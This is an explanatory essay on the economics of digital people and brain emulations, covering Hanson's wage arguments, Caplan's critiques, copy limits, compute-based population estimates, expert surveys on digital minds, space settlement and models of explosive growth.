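Other copies might agree because they value something above their own survival. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Such a group could replace its members before their values drifted, and could limit its own numbers without going to court. He argues that superorganisms would come to dominate an unregulated market, because even a modest productivity advantage lets one group outbid the rest for computers when wages barely cover the cost of hardware.

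In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that contracts and property rights would secure most of the same gains. Before being copied, a person could agree to terms under which the copy starts with certain resources and ends when it can no longer pay to run. He also doubts that shared values are easy to maintain on a large scale, since a team maintains them better than a nation does.

But a contract that requires a copy to end is hard to enforce, because fines won't deter someone who would otherwise cease to exist. The owner of the hardware must either switch her off, whether she likes it or not, or offer her something better than ending, such as a slow retirement. Running a retiree at one-fiftieth of human speed costs about 2% as much as a full-speed worker's hardware, and storing her memories costs another 2%, on the earlier estimate. At 4% each, the retirees from a desk that uses 2,000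 hour-long copies a year would add the running costs of 80 workers every year. Retirement for every temporary copy is affordable only if Hanson's far slower speeds prove practical. Otherwise, most hour-long copies will have to be people who don't mind ending.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson's argument about wages begins with a digital contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy will start from scratch. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which she does if the copy's wages, plus interest on any initial savings, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even start with a loan for her own computer.

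Suppose contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year at first. One lawyer is willing to make copies of herself as long as each would earn more than $30,000: $20,000 to run, $5,000 towards her loan and $5,000 for everything else. Her first copies earn far more than that, but the wage falls as more of them look for work. A colleague who wouldn't want a copy to live on less than $80,000 stops copying when the wage falls to that level, but the first lawyer continues until it reaches $30,000. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, most of them are copies of her, and everyone who won't work for $30,000 has left the profession.

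Copying could drive down lawyers' wages even if most lawyers detested the idea. In an ordinary labour market, a lawyer who will work for very little fills only one job, but copies of her could fill every legal job. Hanson's argument requires a few such people in each trade instead of just one, so that they can't agree among themselves to keep wages up.

The fall in wages would spread even to trades in which no digital person is trained, because someone could borrow money to make copies who intend to learn the trade. This would take time, because jobs differ and people learn most of what they need from colleagues, who at first would mostly be biological. Hanson thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers, since early digital people would lack good bodies.

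Selection would then push wages lower. People who accept hard lives for little pay would leave more copies than others, and lenders would seek them out as the most likely to repay. Hanson thinks wages could stop falling when no capable person finds copies worth making at the current wage, or when a lower income would damage a worker's productivity so much that she couldn't earn even that.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's who dislikes much of *The Age of Em*, accepts this part of its argument. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Caplan calls that model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but writes on Econlib that it "finally comes into its own" once minds can be copied like software.

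### How low is subsistence?

By 2016 Hanson had quantified the claim. Once 1,000 people have been scanned and compete for jobs, and about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available, he expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", his term for all the copies of one human. These people would be about as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic champions. They would be paid roughly alike, and each clan would go by a single name, such as "John".

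Even if wages stayed within a factor of four of hardware costs, workers' lives could differ greatly. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would be 1% or 50% above subsistence, and interprets Hanson as hinting at 50%. A worker would have to save for 100 years to buy one year off at full speed if wages were 1% above subsistence, but for only two years if they were 50% above. If wages were four times the hardware cost, one year's work would pay for three years of leisure.

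For the poorest digital people, poverty would mean having very little time of their own. Even they would not suffer hunger, dirt or disease, since a virtual meal costs next to nothing.

Wages "near the cost of hardware" could also be high, if computers were expensive to rent. In Shulman's account, renting a computer at first costs less than a skilled digital person can earn on it, so people make copies until competition for computers has driven the rent up to meet the falling wage. In the lawyer's case, the two might meet at $80,000. Clients would then still pay a lot for legal work, but nearly all the money would go to the computers' owners, leaving the lawyers poor. Wages would approach $30,000 only as factories made enough hardware to bring the rent down.

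### Biological workers and owners of capital

A biological lawyer doing the same work over the same internet would have to accept the same fee. As hardware got cheaper, that fee would eventually fall below what she needs for food and rent, however good she was at the work.

Hanson argued in 1994 that wages would fall but total wealth would rise, because land, company shares and everything else used alongside labour would become more valuable. He concluded that a worker should live on what she owns. If she held a typical mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to digital people, she would gain more from them than she lost in wages, so she could stop working and still get richer.

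This would work only if lenders could collect. Hanson suggests that they could refuse to lend to anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies at once, if the law allowed it. Ordinary people would also have to own the right assets beforehand. Many people's most valuable asset is their future earnings, which copying would destroy. Hanson proposes that people sell fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He admits that tax rules push them towards a single large asset, a house, and that those who fail to diversify may later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

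A person with no savings could sell only a claim on her future wages, and its price would collapse as soon as investors saw digital workers coming. She would have to sell years ahead, based on a forecast that most people would find absurd. Her outcome depends on redistribution through the tax on uploads and copies that Hanson recommends as a fallback. He notes in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, this tax would take from the poor to give to the relatively rich.

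Caplan complains in his Econlib review that Hanson makes this sound worse than it is. Hanson calls biological humans "marginalized", but people who own most of the world's assets are its shareholders, whether or not they work. Caplan worries instead that they wouldn't keep the assets. Fast ems live through millennia in one calendar year. If each em generation has a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' property, Caplan puts the chance at around 40% a year, which implies about 100 generations a year.

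The calculation assumes the same independent risk in every generation. If early generations built institutions that protected property, the risk would fall over time. Caplan expects it to rise, because ems would develop a separate identity within a few em generations. Hanson hopes that ems will also retire on savings and will want laws that protect slow, rich people who no longer work.

### Who would get copied, and how would employers treat them?

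In his main objection, Caplan asks why employers who could copy anyone wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with almost no personal life. He also expects ems to be slaves, because most people wouldn't see them as human, the law therefore wouldn't treat them as human, and those who made the first copies would control where each one woke up. Hanson doubts that pain motivates people in modern jobs, because employers rarely use it. Caplan answers that free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, worked hard out of fear.

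In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replies that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that none of the many productivity studies he read for the book found docile workers or tortured slaves to be the best at modern jobs. He had challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged 80% of that sample wrong. Hanson counted the same verdicts again and got 63%, or 31% without the disagreements that come from picturing ems as robots. The exercise mostly measures how much of the book depends on whether ems would be like robots, since both men were comparing one set of guesses with another.

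On slavery, Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment or be murder victims. But a volunteer's expectation can be wrong, and her consent doesn't bind whoever holds the file ten years later. Hanson also read about the history of slavery and summarised it on his blog. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some of the summary was wrong and other parts were disputable.

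Hanson's better argument is that low wages leave little profit in owning slaves. If hardware costs $20,000 a year and a free worker earns $30,000, a slave owner saves at most $10,000 a year, and some of that goes on guarding the slave. The argument depends on wages falling close to the cost of hardware. If wages were four times that cost, an owner could save up to $60,000 a year, which is a strong incentive to enslave workers.

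The wage argument holds whether Caplan or Hanson is right, because biological workers couldn't match the price of digital ones. Digital workers would cost only as much as their hardware if Caplan is right, and somewhat more if Hanson is right that they would have love affairs and religions.

Alexander accepts most of Hanson's economics but thinks that even a few of the adjustments Hanson allows for would remove most of what makes the workers human. Employers could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to selected parts of a worker's brain. The worker would have no body to suffer side effects, and the employer could restore a saved copy if something went wrong. An employer with access to the brain's reward centre could make a worker want only to do her current task.

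Hanson answers in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind notices hidden problems. People who focus only on the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. Hanson thinks employers would copy people like Alexander, who writes many long essays while holding a full-time job, more or less unchanged.

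Hanson's evidence comes from unmodified brains, so it shows what works when nobody can adjust them. A commenter on his post pointed out that if one modified worker could do the same job with 10% less processing power, copies of her could take over the whole industry, so research into such changes would be lucrative and fast. A 10% saving would be decisive where wages are close to costs. Hanson may well be right about the first years, when few adjustments work, and he says he offers no long-term assurances.

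### What would limits on copying change?

A single company that owned every digital person could achieve much of the productivity gain without free copying or competition. It could train one person and copy her, keep the best of a hundred, and copy good teams. But wages would fall only if there were several rival families of copies, no cap on their numbers, lenders who could collect, and a growing supply of hardware.

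Requiring the original's consent would do little for wages, because a few willing people could supply all the copies employers want. A cap on the number of copies would do more. Suppose a law allows only 10,000 digital contract lawyers, and clients will pay $60,000 a year for each at that number. If hardware costs $20,000 a year per copy, each copy yields a surplus of $40,000, or $400 million a year in total. The surplus goes to whoever holds the permits, who could be the copies themselves, the original lawyer, an investor or the state.

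A family of copies might limit its own numbers. Hanson expected some families to decide centrally how many copies to make and to charge well above the cost of an additional copy, as software companies do, to recover the cost of training. Some margin is necessary, since nobody will spend $100 million on training if wages only cover hardware. The margin can be small, and in the example above $500 per worker per year is enough. But a family can charge it only while no rival family is about as good.

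In Karnofsky's sample story, anyone who makes a copy must prepay for server time until at least 100 years after the original's birth. Copying a 40-year-old at full speed would therefore mean paying for 60 years in advance, or $1.2 million in this example. Nobody would pay that for an hour's surgery, so temporary copies would almost disappear. Wages for permanent workers could still fall a long way, because someone who expects to run for 60 years has to pay for that server time anyway.

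All such rules are hard to enforce within one country. The email worker's client doesn't know or care where her server is, so a country that banned copying would also have to stop its firms from buying work done by copies abroad. Shulman expects countries with strict rules to drop them or fall behind if unrestricted copying gives their rivals a large lead in economic and military power. Hanson thinks strong global coordination could limit copying, but only with surveillance that would be hard to manage.

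Copies could also be stolen. A digital person is a file, and Hanson warned in 1994 that someone who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves in various hidden corners". He imagined people with physical bodies having skulls designed to self-destruct if anyone broke in, and others refusing to travel as data without strong encryption. Shulman adds that the temptation to steal would be far greater than with ordinary software, because businesses spend much more on labour. Hanson has since pointed to operating systems with mathematically provable security, while Caplan doubts that computers can be made safe from theft. A single successful theft of the best contract lawyer would give the thief $100 million worth of training for nothing, and if he could make her work, he could undercut all 10,000 licensed copies.

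## How many digital people could there be?

The number of digital people a stock of computers could run is its total computing power divided by the amount one person needs. If the computers perform *C* FLOP/s, one person at human speed needs *b* FLOP/s, and everyone runs at *s* times human speed, the number is *C*/(*bs*). The least certain of these quantities is *b*. Carlsmith's best guess is 10^15, and Karnofsky quotes his high-end figure as 10^22.

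### On today's chips

The research organisation Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents. It compares how many 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second with the figure for Nvidia's H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1.979 × 10^15. (The H100's speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, used earlier for one person's hardware, is for more precise 16-bit numbers.)

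Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The same figures imply sales of about 12 million by the middle of that year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's later data, says the stock grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. That would bring it to about 31 million H100-equivalents, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At Carlsmith's best guess, these chips could run about 60 million people at human speed, roughly the population of Italy.

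*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that there could be at most 100 million digital people. This estimate is the higher one even though it is three years older, presumably because it includes all the world's computing hardware and not only AI chips.

For emulations, even 60 million is probably far too many. If one person's synapses take up 100 terabytes, storing them would require the memory of 1,250 H100s, so 31 million H100s could hold only about 25,000 people. Each person would have enough chips to run 2,500 times faster than a human if the chips worked at their peak. But the brain-sized simulation on LineShine reached only about 1% of peak, which would reduce the speed-up to 25 times. The world's AI chips would then run 25,000 people at 25 times human speed, providing about as much subjective time as 600,000 people at human speed.

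### Around 2030

The computing power of newly sold chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the whole stock grows at that rate, it will reach 1.2 billion H100-equivalents in mid-2030, enough for 2.4 billion digital people at Carlsmith's best guess. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports a projection of about 200 million chips by the end of 2028, with the number doubling every nine months. If each chip is equivalent to one H100 and the number doubles twice more, there will be 800 million by mid-2030, enough for 1.6 billion digital people.

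Both projections require a lot of money. Large cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Four more years of 70% growth would bring that total to about 8% of today's world output. If chipmakers instead keep adding 19 million H100-equivalents a year, as they did in the year to mid-2026, the stock will be about 107 million in 2030, enough for 210 million digital people. Epoch AI also sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant.

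### The physical limit on Earth

Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether physics would stop economic growth soon after AI had automated most work. They judged that 10^40 FLOP a year on Earth seems feasible if physical law is the only constraint. At 10^23 FLOP a year per person, that would be enough for 10^17 virtual workers, more than ten million times the present human population.

By Erdil and Besiroglu's figure, 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Divided among 10^17 digital people, that is less than half a watt each, while a human brain uses about 20 watts. To run them on that power, computers would need to do about 5,000 times as many operations per joule as an H100 does today, counting the power its data centre uses. This is well within the limit set by Landauer's principle, since the energy available for each operation could erase nearly 50,000 bits at room temperature.

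With present chips, the limit is lower. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips do, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. One person at 10^15 FLOP/s would therefore need about 700 watts, and all the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 60 trillion people. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider workers who each use as much energy as people do now, for whatever comforts they might want. The population could then grow only by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, to between 8 and 80 trillion.

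The table shows how the number of digital people depends on the computing power each one needs, assuming they run at human speed and chips run at full efficiency. In the row for 10^15, the physical limit would be 10^17 if the row used Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 10^23 FLOP a year (about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s).

| FLOP/s per person | AI chips in mid-2026 | AI chips in mid-2030, if growth continues | Physical limit on Earth |
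| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 6 billion | 240 billion | 3 × 10^19 |
| 10^15 | 60 million | 2.4 billion | 3 × 10^17 |
| 10^17 | 600,000 | 24 million | 3 × 10^15 |
| 10^22 | 6 | 240 | 30 billion |

In the bottom row, all the AI chips in the world could run only a small group of people, but the physical limit would still allow nearly four times as many people as are alive now. The estimate of how much computing power one brain needs greatly affects how many people could run at any given date. It has less effect on when a given population becomes possible, provided that hardware keeps growing. If the stock of hardware grows 2.5 times a year, it grows a hundredfold in five years, so if a person needs 100 times more computing power than Carlsmith thinks, the same population becomes possible five years later.

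Growth at that rate can't last long either. The mid-2026 stock would reach Erdil and Besiroglu's limit after about 32 doublings, which would take 24 years at nine months each.

### Would anyone pay to run them?

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware and electricity for one digital worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, 10^17 workers would cost about 15 million times the world's annual output. Even the 60 million that today's chips could run would have to compete with the chips' present uses, such as answering chatbot queries and choosing which advertisements to show. A firm would run a digital person only if she earned more than the firm could make by using the hardware for something else.

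A standard model of production gives a rough idea of how many workers firms would want. Erdil and Besiroglu use one in which output is proportional to *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3, where *L* is the number of workers, digital or human, and *K* is the stock of buildings, machines and other capital. If capital is fixed, the value of one more worker falls in proportion to *L*^0.3. Firms go on adding digital workers until that value equals the cost of running one. If the cost halves, the number of workers rises by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), which is about ten. (It would rise further if the extra output paid for more capital.)

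In this model, demand for digital workers is almost unlimited, so the price of hardware determines how many there are. This assumes that a digital worker can do any job a human can, and that somebody wants the extra output. Many uses of a digital mind don't fit these assumptions. Someone who has a virtual friend, a virtual therapist and a virtual secretary might not want a second of each, however cheap they became.

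Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, starts from uses of this kind. His report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimates how many "digital minds" there will be up to 2050. He counts AI systems that show several of five traits:

- goals that stay consistent over time
- a stable personality with quirks of its own
- the ability to act in a real or virtual environment
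- the ability to learn and change
- general intelligence

A system doesn't need all five traits, so even an unintelligent program could qualify if it had a coherent personality and learned from its surroundings. The system doesn't have to be conscious either. Shiller chose observable traits because it is easier to tell whether a system looks like something with moral status than whether it has moral status.

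He also grades how strongly a system qualifies. He scores each trait 1, 2 or 3, squares the total, and divides the result by 225, the highest possible value. A virtual friend scores 3 on four traits and 2 on acting in an environment, which gives 14² / 225, or 0.87. He squares the total because he thinks the traits reinforce each other, as when intelligence makes an agent more capable.

Shiller estimates both the demand for digital minds and the supply. For demand, he estimates how many customers each possible product could have, from friends and game characters to employees and robots, and how quickly they would adopt it. For supply, he projects the total computing power of AI chips and assumes that a small share of it will run digital minds. That share is 0.01% in his moderate scenario and 0.1% in his optimistic one, which also assumes faster growth in computing power. He bases the computing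 power each mind needs on Llama 2 7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023.

| Year | Demand, median | Demand, 97.5th percentile | Supply, moderate | Supply, optimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 510 million |
| 2035 | 250 million | 20 billion | 530 million | 14 billion |
| 2045 | 870 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion | 250 billion |

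The estimated number of digital people depends heavily on the benchmark for how much computation each one needs. Llama 2 7B performs about 14 billion operations for each word or word piece it writes. At ten pieces a second, it needs 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about one seven-thousandth of Carlsmith's best guess for a human brain. If the stock of chips grows to 1.2 billion H100-equivalents by 2030, the moderate scenario's 0.01% share of that stock would run only 240,000 digital people at Carlsmith's best guess, compared with Shiller's 44 million digital minds.

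Most of the minds he describes would also be switched off most of the time. He expects a virtual friend to run for six hours a week, because people don't spend much time with their friends and there is no reason to run the program between conversations. If all 250 million minds in the median estimate for 2035 ran for six hours a week, only about 9 million would be running at any given moment.

Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit, and that people's interest in such products and comfort with them will matter more. His median figures support this, since demand stays below even the moderate supply estimate. But at the high end of demand in 2030, customers would want more than four times as many minds as the optimistic scenario supplies, and chip owners would have to allot more than 0.1% of their computing power to them.

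Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, from May 2026, gives a reason to expect fewer digital people. If current trends continue, Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power soon, especially for AI agents that have to keep a lot of text in memory. Access to the most capable systems would become more expensive, and everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones. Shiller could still be right about virtual friends, since a small model could run them. A digital person who needs thousands of times more computing power would have to compete with AI agents for hardware.

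His conclusion also depends on what digital minds are used for. In his median case, most of them keep humans company or help them with daily life, so the number of digital minds depends on the number of humans. But his average across all scenarios comes mostly from a few unlikely ones with enormous numbers of simulated people or replacements for office workers. Karnofsky and Hanson both have workers in mind, and the production model is better for estimating how many of those there could be.

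### What did experts expect?

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Participants gave probabilities and explained their reasoning.

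Caviola and Saad define a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, including a brain simulation. They asked participants to count only minds whose welfare capacity (roughly, how well or badly their lives can go) is at least about that of a typical human. Neither their figures nor Shiller's are a forecast of digital people, because a digital person has to be able to do office work and also matter morally. The minds Caviola and Saad asked about might be conscious but bad at that work, and the ones Shiller counts might do it without being conscious.

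The median participant put the chance that digital minds are possible at 90%, and the chance that someone will eventually create one at 73%. The median probabilities for their arrival by a given year were:

| By | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Participants in the survey estimated how many years after the first digital mind it would take for digital minds' combined welfare capacity to match that of a given number of humans. For a billion humans, the median answer was within five years. Since each digital mind must have at least roughly human capacity, matching a billion humans would take about a billion minds at most. It could take far fewer if some had much larger capacities, but most participants doubted that minds with over a thousand times human capacity would contribute much in the first ten years.

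By Carlsmith's best guess, today's chips could run 60 million digital people. If the chips' total computing power grows 2.5 times a year, they could run a billion after about three years, so there could be enough hardware for the median answer. But this would take nearly all the world's AI chips, unless the minds needed much less computing power than a human brain.

For this question, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, which most of them thought was less than 50% likely. The forecast of a billion minds within five years therefore applies to a world where digital minds arrive fairly early.

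The sample is small, and Caviola and Saad say it probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. They recruited through research groups on digital minds, AI safety organisations and their own contacts, and people who dismiss the subject rarely join such groups. They recommend comparing their results with a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in which the median date for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience was also 2050. So the sample may not have distorted the timing much. There is no comparable check on the forecast of numbers, and participants had almost nothing to base it on.

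### Beyond Earth

The largest estimates depend on digital people settling space. Karnofsky argues that they could do this more easily than biological humans because they can live anywhere computers can run. A biological settler needs air, food and protection from radiation for a whole lifetime, while a computer needs energy, spare parts and a way to get rid of heat. Robots could build more computers from the metal in asteroids. The settlers' virtual surroundings could be as pleasant on an asteroid as on Earth.

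In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many digital people the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support. He assumed that it contains 10^13 stars, that computers built around one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 digital people, and the supercluster 10^38. He also supposed that an average star could sustain 10 billion biological humans, or 10^23 across the supercluster. On these assumptions, the supercluster could support 10^15 times as many digital people as biological ones.

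Bostrom's figure for one star is consistent with Erdil and Besiroglu's for the Earth. The Sun emits nearly 9 billion times the energy they count as reaching the Earth, and Bostrom's computers around a star would perform about 3 billion times as many operations as theirs on Earth. The extra digital people would come mainly from capturing sunlight that now misses the Earth.

The speed of light limits how fast settlers could use these resources, because the volume they can reach grows at most with the cube of time. To double that volume, they must go 26% further. After 1,000 years of expansion at nearly the speed of light, the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000. The supercluster is over 100 million light years across, so reaching Bostrom's total would take tens of millions of years.

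Hanson doubts that fast minds would want to travel through space. To a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, a seven-month trip to Mars would feel like nearly 600 years. It would wait what feels like four days to a month for a reply from Mars, depending on where the planets are, and more than 8,000 years for one from the nearest star.

The traveller could avoid the boredom by running slowly or pausing until she arrived, but everyone at home would live through centuries. If there were already a computer on Mars, she could travel as a radio signal and arrive in 3 to 22 minutes, which would feel like two days to two weeks to the people at home.

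Investors would be reluctant too. In an economy that doubled every month, as Hanson imagines, money left at home for seven months would grow 128-fold, so a Mars mission would have to repay at least 128 times its cost to match it. But if computing power also doubled every month, it would go from today's level to Erdil and Besiroglu's limit on Earth in less than three years. Returns at home would fall as energy became scarce, and a slow trip to an empty asteroid with plenty of sunlight would start to look like a good investment.

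## Would the economy grow explosively?

World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. Hanson imagines it doubling every month, which would be hundreds of times faster. Writers on the subject usually use a lower threshold for explosive growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) sets it at 30% a year, at which output doubles about every 2.6 years. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same threshold.

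### More people, more ideas

Karnofsky bases his case for explosive growth on a feedback loop. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people, who have more ideas. In his simplest illustration, two people live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles production, so they have eight units, enough to feed eight people. If each of those eight has an idea that raises production by half, the next harvest is 205 units.

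For most of history the loop worked, and growth sped up over thousands of years. Davidson thinks it broke in about 1880, when people in the richer countries began having fewer children as output rose. Ideas still raised output, but the extra output made people richer instead of producing more people to have ideas. Income per head in the most advanced economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year.

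Copying would restore the link between more resources and more workers. Parents who can afford another child may not want one, since raising a child takes years of their time and the child needs decades to become a trained worker. Copying a digital person would take only resources, and the copy would start work at once.

In a footnote, Karnofsky gives an example in which 100 people produce 100 units of output a year, and every 10 units are enough to create one more copy. The 100 people also have five ideas a year, which raise productivity by 5%. The table extends the example by assuming that ideas stay in proportion to people, so 200 people would raise productivity by 10% a year. The last column uses the same rules for ideas, but its population grows by 1% a year regardless of output.

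| Year | People, with copying | Output per person | Total output, with copying | Total output, ordinary population growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 1.05 | 116 | 106 |
| 5 | 151 | 1.25 | 189 | 127 |
| 10 | 302 | 2.01 | 607 | 173 |
| 15 | 1,085 | 5.93 | 6,429 | 238 |
| 20 | 1.3 million | 6,352 | 8 billion | 333 |

With copying, output grows by 16% in the first year, 38% in the tenth and 146% in the fifteenth. With ordinary population growth, annual output growth rises only from 6% to 7%.

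The example leaves out nearly everything that might slow the loop. In it, people spend all their output on copies and consume nothing, the thousandth idea raises productivity as much as the first, and land never runs short. A slightly richer model can show which of these omissions matter.

### When does growth accelerate?

Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the number of people looking for ideas. Economists often describe progress with an equation of this form, in which δ is a constant:

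d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^*m* *A*^*f*

If *m* is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas, for instance because they duplicate each other's work. If *f* is below 1, each 1% improvement in technology takes more effort than the last.

Output *Y* depends on technology and on two kinds of input. One kind, *X*, is everything that people can multiply by investing output, which here means machines and copies. The other, *Z*, is fixed, like land:

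*Y* = *A* *X*^(1−*r*) *Z*^*r*

The exponent *r* is the fixed input's share. If *r* is 0.1, doubling machines and copies on the same land multiplies output by 2^0.9, or about 1.87.

Suppose a constant fraction of output goes into making more *X*, and a constant fraction of the copies do research, so that *L* grows as fast as *X*. If *X* grows at a steady rate *g*, more and more machines and copies share the same land, so each produces less. To offset this and keep *X* growing at *g*, technology has to improve at the rate *rg*.

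The equation for ideas gives the rate at which technology actually improves. Its growth rate is δ*L*^*m* *A*^(*f*−1). More researchers push this up, and more advanced technology pushes it down. The two effects balance when technology grows at *mg*/(1−*f*), so it settles towards that rate. If this is faster than the required *rg*, investment yields more each year than the year before. *X* then grows faster, the number of researchers grows faster with it, and the whole economy accelerates. The condition is therefore:

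*m*/(1−*f*) > *r*

For the economy to grow explosively, when people double the number of workers and machines, the extra ideas must more than make up for the land not doubling.

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition with different symbols. They set the left-hand side to 0.32, a figure from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how much research it has taken to keep US productivity growing. At 0.32, doubling the level of technology takes nearly nine times as many researchers. Growth would still accelerate if fixed inputs have a share below 0.32. Doubling machines and copies eventually raises output by a factor of 2.3 if that share is 0.1, but only by a factor of 1.9 if it is 0.4.

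The condition also explains why growth hasn't accelerated over the past century. Higher output no longer leads to more births, so labour counts as a fixed input, and Erdil and Besiroglu put its share at 0.7, far above 0.32. Copying digital people would move that share to the inputs that investment can multiply. Davidson makes the same argument about AI, which could restore the loop if it substituted well enough for human workers in both production and research.

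### Growth without new ideas

Hanson reaches much faster growth by a route that hardly depends on ideas. A firm can buy more machines within months, but the people who run them take about twenty years to grow up. In his scenario, factories can make labour as fast as they make other capital, because a new worker is a computer with a copied mind on it. Workers and machines can then double together. Since growth would come mainly from adding inputs, he expects innovation to matter less to it than it does now. (High speed adds little, because it gives no more labour per unit of hardware than copying does.)

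Hanson estimates the economy's doubling time in two ways. The first starts from the time factories take today to duplicate their own mass, and gives a few weeks. The second extrapolates from human history, which he divides into the eras of foragers, farmers and industry, each with much faster growth than the one before. A similar jump from industry to the next era would cut the doubling time to less than a month, and that era would last only a year or two.

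Three eras contain only two jumps, which is very little to extrapolate from. The factory estimate is weak for a different reason, because making a factory's weight in products is easier than making another factory, which needs a site, a power supply and specialised tools from hundreds of other firms. Hanson's earlier work also estimated slower growth. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, growth in his 2001 model of an economy with machine intelligence rises from 4.3% to around 40% a year, which doubles the economy about every two years.

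They have a similar model of their own, in which technology doesn't improve. Investors put part of output into more digital workers and part into more capital for them to use. If *s* is the fraction of output invested and a digital worker costs *c* dollars, the long-run growth rate is about 1,262 × *s*/*c*^0.7. At their estimate of $15,000 per worker, an economy that invests a fifth of its output would grow by 30% a year.

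The result is sensitive to the cost of running a mind. If a mind takes 10^16 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, the cost rises to $150,000 and growth falls to 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that hardware prices halve about every 2.5 years, which would cancel a tenfold difference in a little over eight years. They ignore the cost of replacing worn-out hardware. If chips and machines lose 30% of their value each year, the economy has to invest two fifths of its output to get the same growth, a share that countries in East Asia have reached.

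Growth of this kind doesn't necessarily make anyone richer. If the population of digital people and their output both rise by 30% a year, output per person stays the same. In Karnofsky's example, however, ideas raise output per person too. Erdil and Besiroglu accept a related criticism of their model. If AI systems don't count as consumers, all the extra output has to go to the existing humans, who might not have much use for thousands of times more of the same goods. This criticism applies less to digital people, who would be consumers themselves, but the growth would also be less impressive because more people would share the output.

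### How fast can robots build robots?

Growth would depend partly on how fast industry could build computers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate how fast industry could expand if AI directed it and robots did the physical work. Excluding permit delays, new power plants and high-tech factories now take about one to three years to build, and Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in ten months. If automated factories could build an equal number of new ones in two years, and three quarters of them did so while the rest made other goods, the number of factories would double roughly every 2.5 years.

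Their other calculation starts from the return on a robot. A robot working almost around the clock does about five times an employee's hours, so if it replaces someone earning $50,000, it might bring in $250,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost around $100,000. Even after $25,000 a year for power, repairs and other running costs, the robot would pay for itself in less than six months. If owners spent all the proceeds on more robots, the number of robots would double more than twice a year.

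This assumes that wages stay at $50,000 even as large numbers of robots enter the labour market. Adding so many workers would push wages down, whether they were robots or copies of digital people. The return on robots would fall as well, unless demand for their work grew as fast as their number. The factory estimate is more useful because it depends on building time, not on wages.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on LessWrong, arrives at a similar figure from US data on what each industry buys from the others. The first post assumes full automation but no other improvement in technology. It estimates that an economy concentrating on the industries it needs to reproduce itself could double in about a year, even after allowing for construction delays and resource depletion. At moderate savings rates, doubling would take about two years.

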